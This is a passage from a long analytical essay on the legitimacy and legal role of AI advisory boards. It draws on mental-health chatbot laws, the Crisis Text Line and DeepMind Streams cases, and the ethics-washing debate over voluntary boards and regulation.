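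Ignorance of a danger protects a company less than it might seem to. Negligence covers dangers that the company should have known about, and strict liability for a defect doesn't depend on knowledge. Employees and users will also complain about a dangerous product, so even a company without a board will have emails showing that it knew of the danger. A company that asks for advice and follows it can show the jury that it took care. A board's warning mainly hurts a company that ignored it without a good reason. The best protection is to write down the reason at the time, and a duty to respond to the board would produce that record.

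A 2005 US law set up a compromise for medicine. Hospitals can report errors to specialist safety organisations, and courts generally can't use those reports against them, but patients can still get the ordinary medical records. A similar rule for AI boards could protect members' preliminary discussions, so that engineers speak freely, but it shouldn't cover test results or final recommendations. If it did, a developer could send its worst findings to the board to keep them from the people it had harmed.

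### "We remain responsible for the decisions we make"

OpenAI included this sentence in its announcement of the Expert Council. It was probably meant to reassure people that the company wouldn't hide behind its advisers. The argument behind it is roughly this:

1. Whoever makes the final decision about a tool, and could have decided otherwise, is responsible for that decision.
2. OpenAI makes the final decisions about ChatGPT, and its council can only advise.
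3. Therefore OpenAI is responsible for those decisions, whatever the council advised.

This argument rightly implies that OpenAI can't excuse a bad product by saying that eminent psychologists had looked at it. It also implies that the plan for erotic chat was OpenAI's own, since the council had opposed it. But it doesn't show that OpenAI alone is responsible. An adviser who carelessly called a dangerous feature safe would be partly responsible too, without reducing the company's share.

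A company can also be responsible for a decision without having to answer to anyone for it. Six weeks earlier, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) had used a different word, saying that the company "remains accountable for the choices we make". Bovens's *Two Concepts of Accountability* distinguishes accountability as a virtue, which is a good quality in an organisation, from accountability as a mechanism, through which a forum can hold the organisation to account. OpenAI's sentence makes sense as a claim to the virtue, but it is incomplete as a description of a mechanism because it doesn't say who may question the company or what happens if its answers are poor. The forums with real power over OpenAI are its directors, the courts and the state attorneys general.

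OpenAI's defence in the Raine case shows how little the company conceded in the sentence. In a November 2025 court filing, it argued that Adam Raine's misuse of ChatGPT had at least contributed to his death. This doesn't strictly contradict its earlier statement, since a company can accept that a decision was its own and still deny that the decision caused a particular harm. But a parent who read the announcement might reasonably have expected OpenAI to accept more responsibility.

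The argument's weak point is its claim that the company keeps the final decision, which would not be entirely true if the board had a veto. Suppose the board in the invented case could have blocked the chatbot but approved it. The developer would still be responsible, because it built the chatbot, chose to submit it for approval, and could still have held it back after the board approved it. The board would share the blame if it had seen the test results and had enough time to understand them. If management had hidden the results, most of the blame would fall on the company.

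By contrast, if the board blocks a chatbot that would have saved lives, the board is mainly responsible for the loss, because the company wanted to launch and couldn't. Meta's Oversight Board took a similar risk when it ordered the company to remove Hun Sen's video. If Cambodia had responded by shutting down the internet, Hun Sen's government would have deserved most of the blame, but the board would have owed Cambodians an explanation that Meta couldn't give on its behalf. People whom a blocked product would have helped are even less likely to get an explanation, because they may never learn that the product existed.

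If the board had a veto, it would therefore need oversight itself. A veto might also increase the members' legal risk, since a court could more easily find that they had taken responsibility for protecting users. It would also give the company a tempting excuse, because "our independent board approved it" is much more convincing when the board could have said no. A developer that gives its board a veto should insure the members, publish the information they saw before each decision, and let affected people appeal both approvals and refusals to someone whom neither the company nor the board appointed.

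## How legitimacy differs from legal compliance

Developers often respond to criticism of an AI tool by saying that it is legal, which can be true without answering the complaint. An organisation is legally compliant on a given date if it meets every requirement of the law then in force that applies to it, and a regulator or court settles any dispute about that. Power is legitimate to the degree that it is justified to the people subject to it, and no court can give a final ruling on this.

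Compliance still matters because a legal duty binds a company whether or not it cares about its reputation, and often gives an injured person a way to sue. But an organisation can follow the wording of a rule while defeating its purpose, as Edmonton's police arguably did when they submitted their privacy assessment the day before the cameras went live.

### Beetham's three conditions

The political theorist David Beetham (1991), in *The Legitimation of Power*, divides legitimacy into three conditions. As GSDRC's *Alternative understandings of legitimacy* explains them, power must conform to established rules, the powerful and the people under them must share beliefs that justify those rules, and there must be evidence that those people consent to the power. Legality is therefore one part of legitimacy. Beetham calls a breach of the rules illegitimacy, a lack of shared beliefs to support them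 a legitimacy deficit, and the withdrawal of consent delegitimation.

Suppose a public hospital uses a chatbot to decide which patients see a psychiatrist first. The hospital meets the first condition if the law allows this. It may meet the second if staff and patients agree that those in most danger should go first, and the chatbot can identify them. If the chatbot turns out to favour people who describe their symptoms fluently, the hospital can no longer justify the system by that belief, even if no law forbids it. To meet the third, the hospital could point to a patients' association that has publicly agreed to the system and is free to withdraw its agreement.

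Consent is usually the hardest condition of legitimacy for an AI developer to meet. Using a chatbot at 3 a.m. is weak evidence of consent if nobody else is available, and a passer-by scanned by a camera has done nothing that could count as agreeing. Board members can't consent on behalf of the people affected, because those people haven't authorised them to.

Beetham disagreed with the sociologist Max Weber. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy*, Weber held that a regime is legitimate if its participants have certain beliefs about it. On that account, a company could become more legitimate just by running a good advertising campaign. Beetham requires that the company's power can actually be justified in terms of people's beliefs, so an observer can find that the public is mistaken about a company. A society's shared beliefs may be cruel or badly informed,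 which is a weakness in Beetham's account. But his account is still more useful than Weber's for judging a board, because it gives the board something to investigate besides opinion polls.

RSA's *The legitimacy threat to business, politics and welfare* (2013) suggests that this way of thinking could apply to business with some modification. One might object that these conditions suit governments, which can imprison people, but not companies, whose customers can leave. The objection is fairly strong for a spelling checker but much weaker in a sensitive domain, where the affected people often aren't customers and may not know that the tool exists.

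### Participation, procedure and results

Political scientists who study the European Union classify legitimacy differently, by its source. Fritz Scharpf's *Governing in Europe* (1999) distinguishes input legitimacy, which comes from people taking part in decisions, from output legitimacy, which comes from decisions that solve their problems. Vivien Schmidt's *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (2013) adds "throughput" legitimacy, which depends on the process in between, such as whether it is open, competent and fair.

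An advisory board could add some input legitimacy by seating people who have used a crisis line, throughput legitimacy by publishing reasons, and output legitimacy by reducing dangerous replies. Schmidt argues that more participation can partly make up for worse results, or the reverse, but that a good process can't make up for a lack of either. A bad process can still damage both. If she is right, a developer gains little legitimacy from a board with an excellent charter if the chatbot is dangerous and no affected person had a say in it.

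Management scholars often study perceived legitimacy instead, which is people's belief that a power is justified and can be measured with surveys. Mark Suchman (1995), in *Managing Legitimacy*, defined legitimacy as a general perception that an organisation's actions are desirable or proper within some set of social norms. He recognised that an organisation can depart far from those norms and keep its legitimacy because nobody notices. Perceived legitimacy is useful to a company because people who believe in an institution are more likely to accept its decisions. But a company can lose it overnight, without changing its conduct, if a journalist describes that conduct accurately.

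### What the law requires of a mental health chatbot

A developer of a mental health chatbot has to comply with several laws at once, and some of the most important duties under those laws haven't taken effect yet. The EU AI Act dates below come from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. The dates for California's newest law come from the text published by the news organisation CalMatters (2026).

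| Law | Position in December 2026 | Main demands |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Bans on certain practices since February 2025, most other rules since August 2026, high-risk rules from December 2027 or August 2028 | No harmful manipulation; tell users that they are talking to AI; further duties if the system is high-risk |
| EU data protection law (GDPR) | In force since 2018 | A legal basis for using personal data, with stricter conditions for health data; an impact assessment if the risk is high |
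| California, SB 243 | In force | A protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts |
| California, Adam's Law | Signed in September 2026; main duties from July 2027 | Risk assessments, time limits for children, outside audits |
| Illinois limits on AI therapy | In force since August 2025 | Only licensed professionals may provide therapy |
| Medical device rules, EU and US | In force | Evidence that the product is safe and works, if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat |

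The AI Act bans harmful manipulation and the harmful exploitation of people's vulnerabilities, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*. A chatbot that deliberately played on a depressed user's loneliness to sell subscriptions could violate these bans. The Act's heavier duties apply only to high-risk systems, and lawmakers have postponed those duties. For AI in medical devices, they moved the start from August 2027 to 2 August 2028, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*. One reason was that the technical standards weren't ready. By October 2026, the European standards bodies had published one of them, on quality management.

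Adam's Law, which OpenAI supported, is named after Adam Raine, whose parents are suing OpenAI over his death. By default, the law limits a child's chatbot use to one hour per session and two hours a day. Companies must take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from encouraging a child to self-harm, claiming to be conscious or expressing romantic interest. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, writes that a company must alert parents if the chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, but the law lets a company choose how to respond to a credible and imminent threat. It can notify a parent whose account is linked, unless this would put the child in serious danger, or give the child a direct route to a crisis line. If the company knows from the conversations that a child has seriously self-harmed, it must tell a parent if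 practicable.

Illinois went further in one respect by barring AI from making therapeutic decisions or holding therapeutic conversations with clients, though licensed therapists may use it for tasks such as scheduling and notes. Each violation carries a fine of up to $10,000. Lists of similar laws differ because their compilers count different things. Ruder (2026) lists seven states in *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots*. Moen (2026) lists six that regulate such tools in *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots*, a page on an app maker's website. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) count at least eight in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*. Illinois and four other states are on all three lists.

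California nearly joined them with a bill that would have banned companies from offering therapy through a companion chatbot. Its author said in a statement from Senator Padilla's office that AI "cannot be the professional itself". The Senate passed the bill by 40 votes to 0 and the Assembly by 74 to 1, but LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026) records that the governor vetoed it on 30 September. The same chatbot, with the same risk to the person using it, can therefore comply with the law in California and break it in Illinois, and it is hard to believe that the company's moral position differs between the two states.

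### Whether these laws require outside advice

None of these laws appears to require an advisory board, or to relax any duty for a developer that has one, though a few come close to requiring outside advice.

Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires some deployers, including public bodies and private providers of public services, to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they use it. *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the IAACT* (2025), from the Spanish consumer organisation CECU, describes this as a self-assessment with few procedural requirements beyond submitting a completed template. The European Commission's *Recital 96* adds that deployers "could involve" representatives of affected groups and independent experts. This creates no duty, because recitals only help to interpret a law and "could" makes the involvement optional. The requirement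 also covers only uses listed in the Act, so it would apply to a public ambulance service's chatbot that ranks emergency calls but not to a therapy chatbot that is high-risk only because it is a medical device.

Article 35(9) of the EU's GDPR requires an organisation preparing an impact assessment to seek, where appropriate, the views of the people whose data it will use or of their representatives. The EU's data protection authorities also advise organisations to record their reasons if they depart from those views or decide not to ask for them. This amounts to a small duty to respond, though organisations do not have to publish the response. An advisory board might help a developer meet this duty if it included patients, but not if it consisted only of professors.

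Adam's Law requires a company to describe any child safety organisation, expert or researcher it consulted when it developed new tests, but those provisions don't require it to consult one. By January 2028, and every two years after that, the company must test its safety features with representative samples of children and parents. The law's audit requirements are stricter. An outside auditor with no financial interest in the company must receive the documents it reasonably needs and sign its report under penalty of perjury. The state's Attorney General receives a summary and can demand the full report for cause, and the public sees only a high-level summary. The first audit of an existing chatbot isn't due until January 2029. Because the auditors check only whether the company follows the law, they don't assess whether offering a companion chatbot to lonely 13-year-olds is a good idea.

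Of the twelve state laws on companion chatbots that Tobey and colleagues compared before Adam's Law, only Oregon's requires clinical expertise. A company there must use clinical best practices and expertise to decide how its chatbot responds when someone keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after being given a crisis line number. Either a clinical board or a single psychiatrist employed by the company could provide that expertise.

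Consulting outside experts doesn't count toward compliance in Illinois, because a chatbot advised by psychiatrists is still not a licensed therapist. Medical device rules involve outsiders at two points. A research ethics committee normally has to approve any formal clinical study of a therapy chatbot, and the FDA can consult its outside advisers, as it did at a November 2025 meeting on AI mental health devices. In both cases the outsiders' authority comes from the law. Adam's Law also relies on device regulation, because it lets a chatbot try to diagnose or treat a child only if the FDA regulates the chatbot as a device and federal health privacy law covers it.

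### Crisis Text Line shares data with a company

Crisis Text Line is an American charity whose volunteers answer people in distress by text message. Becker's Hospital Review's *Suicide hotline ends data sharing with own for-profit after ethics concerns* reports that the charity had exchanged 219 million messages since its launch in 2013. Such conversations are valuable for training AI because they record what very upset people wrote and what helped calm them.

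The charity part-owned a company, Loris.ai, which used anonymised conversations from the helpline to develop software for customer service agents. According to the BBC's *Mental health helpline ends data-sharing relationship*, the software was meant to help agents understand the sentiment in a chat. For a time the same person ran both organisations. The helpline's leaders believed what they had learned about calming people could reduce stress elsewhere and help fund a free service.

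The helpline removed identifying details before sharing the data and gave texters a link to its terms, which mentioned data sharing. Its chief data scientist had also set up a data ethics committee of outside academics and technologists. The committee's best-known published work was about sharing data with academic researchers, and it is unclear whether anyone asked it about Loris. If nobody did, its remit left out the most controversial use of the data. If the committee was asked and agreed, its members missed a problem that the public saw almost immediately.

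Politico reported on Friday, 28 January 2022 that the helpline Crisis Text Line was sharing conversation data with an AI company. In its defence, the helpline quoted the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American privacy group, which had called it "a model steward of personal data". The Verge's *Crisis Text Line stops sharing conversation data with AI company* (2022) reports EPIC's reply that the praise came from a 2018 letter and was based on a conversation about sharing data with academics, not on a technical review. EPIC also said in a statement that using these messages for commercial research crossed an ethical line, however well the data had been anonymised. The helpline ended the agreement the following Monday.

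No regulator or court appears to have found the arrangement unlawful. The main US health privacy law mostly covers insurers and conventional health care providers, and probably didn't apply to a free text line. The helpline could also say that texters had agreed to its terms. But those terms ran to 50 paragraphs, according to The Waltonian's *The Crisis Text Line Responds to Scrutiny Over Sharing Data with For-Profit*. At ten seconds a paragraph, they would take more than eight minutes to read, which is a long time for someone thinking about suicide. Silicon Republic reports concerns that users hadn't understood what they were agreeing to, and notes that researchers have sometimes traced anonymised records back to individuals.

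In Beetham's terms, the helpline seems to have met the first condition and failed the second. Few people believe that someone in a suicidal crisis should have to read a contract to keep their conversation from being used to help a software company. The outcry showed that the helpline had lost much of the consent it thought it had. The researcher danah boyd, a founding director who had voted on these matters, wrote in *Crisis Text Line, from my perspective* that the board had concluded it was wrong to share the data.

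A helpline depends on people trusting it at the worst moment of their lives, and some will stay silent if they think a company may use what they write. Still, nobody has shown that sharing the data harmed a particular texter, and money from Loris might have paid for answers to more people in crisis. If the data really was anonymous, one could argue that texters lost nothing. But the charity could have asked them for permission a week or two later, when they were calmer. Far fewer would have agreed, which would have helped the charity judge how meaningful the original consent was.

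The helpline also gave up less than it seemed to by ending the agreement. boyd wrote that it had shared no data since its leadership changed in 2020, so the arrangement was already out of use. The petition *Ask Crisis Text Line to Reform Its Data Ethics* called the change positive but nowhere near enough, and still asked for a public code of ethics and a safe way for volunteers and staff to discuss how the helpline used conversations. That request was reasonable, because the helpline's perceived legitimacy collapsed over a weekend because of something it had been doing for years, and an insider with a safe way to object might have raised the problem much earlier.

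### DeepMind's Streams and its review panel

DeepMind's work with the Royal Free, a group of London hospitals, shows the reverse problem. The tool was useful and an independent panel existed, but the use of data broke the law. DeepMind developed the tool, an app called Streams, and the Royal Free deployed it to alert doctors and nurses to patients at risk of acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function that can kill.

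DeepMind and the hospital began working together in July 2015, after the hospital's clinicians approached the company. DeepMind announced the panel later, in February 2016, along with DeepMind Health itself (DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel, 2017). Its nine members included Richard Horton, who edited the medical journal *The Lancet*, and the former member of parliament Julian Huppert, who chaired it. Suleyman and King (2017) write in *Independent Reviewers release first annual report on DeepMind Health* that the company chose people who "could be angry and critical" and gave them full access to its work. This was much better access than most boards get.

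On 3 July 2017 the Information Commissioner's Office, the British data protection regulator, announced that the Royal Free hospital had broken the law. Digital Health News' *DeepMind Health told to change its public perception* reports that the hospital had given DeepMind the records of 1.6 million patients. Most of them did not have a kidney injury. The hospital had relied on patients' implied consent to the use of their records for their own care, but it had used the records to test an app. *NHS, DeepMind and the ICO*, by the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch, notes that patients hadn't received enough information about this or about their right to opt out. The regulator required the hospital to establish a proper legal basis for future work, among other things, according to Wired-Gov's *Royal Free NHS Foundation Trust update, July 2019* (2019).

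The panel published its first report two days later. It criticised the agreement for lacking clarity and DeepMind for engaging too little with the public, but found no evidence that the company intended to share patient data with Google (ITPro, *Review agrees that DeepMind-NHS deal "lacked clarity"*, 2017). The campaign group medConfidential complained that the report answered none of the obvious questions about unlawful copying.

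The complaint is partly fair. The panel couldn't have prevented an agreement made before it existed, and with a regulator already investigating, it had some reason to leave the legal question alone. But it had existed for 17 months by then, and for almost a year before the hospital began using Streams in January 2017. A panel with full access could have asked early on which law allowed DeepMind to hold the records of people with healthy kidneys. If its members did ask privately, the public didn't learn of it until after the regulator had acted, partly because the panel reported only once a year.

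The law also put the main duty on the hospital, which controlled the data, and the regulator's findings were about the hospital. The panel, however, reviewed DeepMind. DeepMind stressed that it had only followed the hospital's instructions, but admitted that it had underestimated the complexity of the rules on patient data. In its reply to the panel, DeepMind Health (2017) also conceded that the 2015 agreement could have been much more detailed. Any board that reviews a developer can miss legal problems on the deployer's side. It should be able to ask what the deployer is legally allowed to do, because a developer can build a careful product on data that the deployer had no right to share.

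By Schmidt's and Scharpf's distinctions, Streams did best on output legitimacy. By the Royal Free London's own account, nurses said the app saved them about two hours a day. These benefits didn't make the original data sharing lawful, and the hospital could have tested the app on far fewer records or on invented ones. A year later, lawyers commissioned by the hospital found that its use of Streams by then complied with the law. King (2018), in *Royal Free London publishes findings of legal audit in use of Streams*, notes that their report also made three recommendations for DeepMind. The regulator's order had led to the audit and a sounder basis for the work, which the panel's advice alone might never have done.

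The second report of the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) covered law, security, patient involvement and the panel's own governance. That November, DeepMind announced that the Streams team would move to Google, and it disbanded the panel. Many patients had cared most about keeping their records away from Google, so they lost the panel when its judgement would have been most useful to them.

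### Experiments on perceived legitimacy

Companies sometimes hope that a board will make people more willing to accept their decisions. Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, tested something close to this with 93 American Facebook users. Each participant saw four decisions to remove a post or leave it up. The researchers told them that each decision came from a paid contractor, an algorithm, a panel of experts or a jury of users. They had actually assigned the posts, outcomes and deciders at random, so any difference in perceived legitimacy between the deciders came from the label.

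The nine posts involved violence, hate speech or misinformation. The researchers chose them mainly because an earlier group of 56 people had disagreed about them. Participants rated each decision on five questions, such as whether they trusted the process and whether Facebook should keep using it. The answers added up to a score between 5 and 25.

Expert panels scored significantly higher than both juries (by 1.7 points) and algorithms (by 1.8 points). The researchers had expected juries to do better than experts because juries are independent and democratic. Experts also scored a point higher than contractors, but that difference could easily be due to chance. About half of the participants picked the algorithm as the most impartial process, yet it scored no better than the others overall, so people evidently want more from a decision-maker than impartiality.

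Whether participants agreed with the decision mattered much more than who had made it. Each step of agreement added about 1.9 points. If a step means one point on the study's five-point opinion scale, as seems likely, going from strong disagreement to strong agreement would add about 7.5 points, four times the largest gap between two processes. Expert panels didn't noticeably soften the effect of disagreement. This is discouraging for a company that wants a board to make unpopular decisions acceptable, although a study of this size could have missed a modest effect.

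The results may not carry over well to AI developers. The participants were bystanders who read a sentence or two about each process, and the panel made the decision instead of advising a company that could ignore it. The participants also did not know who had chosen the experts. This is slightly worrying because it suggests that a company can gain some perceived legitimacy just by mentioning experts, which is partly why ethics washing is tempting.

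An earlier experiment, *Artificial Intelligence for Political Decision-Making in the European Union* (Starke and Lünich, 2020), used Scharpf's and Schmidt's categories directly. Starke and Lünich asked 572 people about EU decisions made by politicians, by AI, or by both together. Participants thought citizens had the most say when politicians decided alone. They rated the process and the results about the same whether politicians decided alone or with AI, but they tended to see decisions by AI alone as illegitimate. Human involvement seems to matter to people, though the study doesn't show whether an outside board would count as human involvement.

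A more relevant experiment would describe the same crisis chatbot to all participants and vary whether the developer had a board, whether the board could publish, and whether the developer had followed its advice. If people rated a powerless board as highly as a powerful one, perceived legitimacy would be a poor guide to actual legitimacy.

### What a board can add to legality

A board is most useful where the law leaves a company with a choice. Adam's Law, for example, lets a company either notify a suicidal child's parent or connect the child to a crisis line. The safer choice depends on the family, and a board with a children's advocate and a crisis clinician is better placed than the company's lawyers to work out a default. If the board also publishes its reasons, parents and teenagers can understand the company's decision and dispute it.

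A board can also notice when people's consent is formally valid but not meaningful, as at Crisis Text Line. It can examine a product years before the relevant law takes effect. A developer of a therapy chatbot has until August 2028 to meet the AI Act's high-risk rules for medical devices, and people will be using such chatbots before then.

No board can waive a legal duty. If a chatbot manipulates vulnerable people in a way that the AI Act prohibits, the manipulation is still illegal even if the board unanimously approves it. A board also cannot consent for other people. A patient on DeepMind's panel could have agreed to share their own records, but not those of the other 1.6 million patients.

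In English law, the National Health Service Act 2006 enables the authorities to let organisations use confidential patient information without consent for some medical purposes, and an independent Confidentiality Advisory Group advises them on applications. The group's advice can help to lift a duty of confidence only because Parliament created the power and gave the decision to a public authority. Data protection law still applies. A company can't give its own board a similar power by writing it into a charter.

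The law also limits what a board may do. Members need a lawful way to read users' conversations with a crisis chatbot, and users may object to strangers reading them, even for the users' protection. A board that ignored this would repeat the helpline's mistake.

### Whether only elected institutions can legitimate this power

Some critics would say that this gives boards too much credit, because a board can make a company's decisions wiser without giving the company any right to make them. Developers of widely used AI tools have power over millions of people, and on this view, in a democracy they should be accountable to those people as equals. A board appointed by the company doesn't provide that accountability, because voters can't remove it as they can a government.

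Company boards have a weaker claim to legitimacy than judges and central bankers, who are usually cited in the boards' defense because they are often unelected too and most people accept their authority. Elected legislatures created those public offices, set their limits and can change the rules, while a company writes its board's charter and can often rewrite it. The West Midlands police committee has a stronger claim to legitimacy than a company board because its commissioner is elected.

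Elected institutions have gaps of their own. Children can't vote on rules for the chatbots they use. California's legislature doesn't represent users in Kenya, though its rules may shape the product they get. Elected bodies also disagree with each other, as when California's governor vetoed a ban on AI therapy that only one legislator had voted against. And majorities can be indifferent to people who are mentally ill or often stopped by police. A board can at least make sure someone hears from these people before a product launches.

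The objection seems right about the largest decisions. Legislatures should decide whether police may scan faces in the street, or whether a machine may act as a therapist at all, and a company can't settle either question by pointing to its board's approval. The objection is less convincing about the thousands of smaller choices that any realistic law leaves open, such as how long a chatbot should talk to a suicidal person before it brings in a human. Somebody at the company will make those choices anyway. A board that hears from affected people and publishes its reasons makes that power easier to justify, even if the board can't make it fully legitimate.

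## Whether voluntary boards weaken or support regulation

A board that makes a company's power easier to justify may also give legislators a reason not to regulate it. Critics call this ethics washing, which means using ethical scrutiny to deflect criticism or regulation without changing conduct. If they are right, even a competent board could leave the public worse off by preventing a law that would have protected people better.

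### The ethics washing argument

Ben Wagner, who studies technology policy, gave an early version of the argument in *Ethics as an Escape from Regulation* (2018). He thought that companies and governments were turning to ethics because it was easier than law, and that a company could choose whichever ethical framework suited it.

In a 2019 article for the German newspaper Der Tagesspiegel, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger described his work in the group that wrote the EU's ethics guidelines for AI. Only a handful of its 52 experts were ethicists. He helped draft a list of "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow, such as autonomous weapons and the scoring of citizens. Other members objected to the term, and the published guidelines call these uses "critical concerns". Metzinger concluded that industry cultivates ethical debates to delay effective regulation, though he still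 considered the guidelines the best in the world.

Applied to advisory boards, the argument is roughly this:

1. A visible board makes legislators and voters less likely to demand a law.
2. The company can ignore or close its board, which it can't do with a law.
3. Therefore the public ends up with less protection than if the board had never existed.

The conclusion also depends on the unstated assumption that legislators would otherwise have passed a law that protected people better than the board does. If no such law was coming, a weak board may still be better than nothing.

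In *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2020), the legal scholar Elettra Bietti accepts much of this criticism but warns against dismissing ethics altogether, which she thinks critics do when they equate moral philosophy with a company's ethics board. People need moral reasoning to decide which laws to pass and to explain what is wrong with a sham board. Bietti is right about this, but she defends ethics much more than she defends boards, and someone could agree with her entirely and still want to abolish every company-appointed board. Wagner also accepts that a voluntary scheme can be worthwhile if it meets certain conditions, including independent external oversight and a clear statement of how the company's commitments relate to the law.

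### Whether a board reduces the demand for a law

Some of the best evidence comes from environmental policy. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2019), Malhotra, Monin and Tomz found in experiments that modest voluntary programmes by companies reduced support for strict government rules among voters, activists and government officials. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part. The experiments measured what people said they wanted, so the effect on actual legislation could be smaller. But if the pattern holds for AI, one developer's advisory board would do little to prevent a law, while a scheme that all the leading developers joined could do much more.

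In 1974 leading biologists voluntarily paused some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and the next year they agreed on safety rules at a conference in Asilomar, California. The US government made similar rules a condition of its research grants in 1976. Congress then considered several bills that would have covered private companies too, but passed none. The voluntary rules probably contributed to the bills' failure, along with lobbying by scientists and growing evidence that the work was safer than people had feared. *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, argues from the history of biotechnology, nuclear weapons and polygraphs that self-policing by technical experts is never enough.

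Europe's experience suggests the opposite. Two years after the guidelines that disappointed Metzinger, the European Commission proposed the AI Act, which became law in 2024. The Act bans social scoring, one of his red lines, but doesn't cover military AI. Its preamble refers to the guidelines. The ethics debate may have delayed the law, but it didn't prevent it.

Kenji Yoshino of Meta's Oversight Board told Frazier and colleagues that he had seen no evidence of the board slowing regulation, including the EU's Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms. He considers self-governance and regulation compatible, arguing that only legislators can stop some races to the bottom and that legislators will step in whether or not a company has a board.

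The dates are consistent with this. The European Commission proposed the Digital Services Act in December 2020, a month before the board published its first rulings, and the EU adopted it in 2022. But Yoshino, as a board member, has an obvious interest in the answer, and he reviews Meta's decisions about posts, so he would not normally see what its lobbyists tell legislators. The law's passage also doesn't show that the board had no effect on its contents, or on laws elsewhere that never passed.

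Internal lobbying documents would be the best evidence of whether voluntary boards weaken regulation. If they showed that Meta's staff had planned to use the board as an argument against particular bills, and legislators who dropped those bills gave the board as a reason, the ethics washing charge would be hard to deny. Researchers could also repeat the environmental experiment with legislators' staff, telling half of them that a developer has an advisory board and asking all of them how strict the law should be. If the two groups gave similar answers, Yoshino's position would look much stronger.

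The Trump administration's approach to AI is a more recent test. On 29 September 2026, leaders of six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard report that the companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor to assess them, and a committee of directors to review the auditor's reports (*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding". Duball concludes that the United States will stick with self-regulation (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

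This looks a lot like what the critics predicted, since an industry-wide promise has taken the place of a possible federal law. However, Trump said the same day that he would never stifle the technology's growth, so he would probably have opposed a strict law even without the accord. The accord also states that turning its promises into law over time may make sense. And it didn't stop California, where the governor's office announced further steps towards mandatory standards seven weeks later in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026).

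### Whether a law would protect people better

Companies can abandon their boards. Google closed its council after nine days, and Axon replaced its board with a weaker one. Companies can also drop written commitments. Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can't Rely on Companies and Governments Alone*, by a founding member of Meta's Oversight Board, criticises Anthropic for removing a central promise from its safety policy in February 2026, which was not to train or deploy models until adequate safety measures were in place. Anthropic's chief scientist said that unilateral commitments no longer made sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". A board is vulnerable to the same pressure, because management can always say that following its advice would only help a less careful rival. Management could not use that excuse against a law that binds every company.

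But a company's promise can outlast a law. Axon accepted its board's advice against face recognition on body cameras in June 2019. That October, California's governor signed a law banning police from using the technology on such cameras for three years. Legislators had introduced the bill before the board reported, so the board did not inspire the law, but it evidently didn't prevent it. The ban expired at the end of 2022. Axon could have dropped its promise at any time, but kept it until the Edmonton trial in December 2025. For the nearly three years in between, Californians had only Axon's promise, which didn't apply to other manufacturers.

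The weakest part of the ethics washing argument is its assumption that a better law would otherwise have passed. California's governor vetoed the ban on AI therapy and EU legislators postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules, but nobody has shown that an advisory board caused either decision. The argument is much more convincing when a legislature is close to acting and the industry offers something milder instead. A board could reduce this risk by saying publicly that its existence is no reason to delay a law. It could also insist on a charter clause forbidding the company from citing the board when lobbying against regulation.

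### When courts accept a company's own structures

A board could also weaken a law that already exists. The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how this happened with American employment law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but gave employers little guidance on how to comply. Employers responded by creating anti-discrimination policies, equal opportunity offices and internal grievance procedures. Personnel managers and lawyers recommended these measures to each other, partly as protection against lawsuits, until most large employers had them. Judges then began to see the measures as normal practice for a responsible employer, and some treated their existence as evidence that the employer hadn't discriminated. Edelman called this "legal endogeneity", because the organisations that a law regulates end up shaping what the law means.

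In *When Organizations Rule* (2011), Edelman and four colleagues tested the theory on a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions in employment discrimination cases from 1965 to 1999. They distinguished between judges who only mentioned a company's structure, judges who considered it relevant, and judges who deferred to it, inferring fair treatment from the structure without examining whether it worked. Deference became more common over time. It was most likely when the worker suing had little power, and when the legal question concerned something judges couldn't observe directly, such as an employer's motives.

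Most disputes end without a published opinion, so the study's sample may not represent what happens to ordinary complaints. Judicial deference also doesn't show that the structures were useless. In a study of 708 private workplaces from 1971 to 2002, Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006) found that employers who made particular people or committees responsible for diversity later had more women and Black employees in management, while diversity training did little. Because some structures worked much better than others, judges were wrong to accept them without checking.

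An advisory board could plausibly gain the same standing in AI law. In a negligence case, a court could treat a panel of eminent psychiatrists as evidence that the developer took reasonable care. The US Supreme Court took a similar step in employment law in 1998, when it gave employers a defence against some harassment claims if they had taken reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment and the worker had unreasonably failed to use their procedures. A bereaved parent or a man whom police wrongly arrested may be suing an AI developer with far more money, and may have no way to know how its board worked. Courts' deference to the board would matter less under strict liability, where being careful is no defence.

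California legislators have considered something stronger than deference. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025) reports that the March 2025 version of SB 813 would have given developers civil immunity for harm caused by AI that a state-designated private body had certified. The law firm Pillsbury described this "certification shield" as a defence against certain claims. A person injured by a certified chatbot might then have lost in court even if the certifier had done its job badly. The governor's later executive order describes the enacted version as a framework for certifying organisations that review AI systems and recommend improvements, and doesn't mention immunity.

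A board that publishes its advice is also harder to misuse in court than an internal grievance procedure, because an injured person can point to the recommendations that the developer refused. The risk is greatest when a board works in private, since the developer can advertise the members' names while withholding their objections. Courts could avoid repeating the employment cases by crediting a company for its board only if the company discloses what the board advised and how it responded.

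### Boards as a faster source of rules

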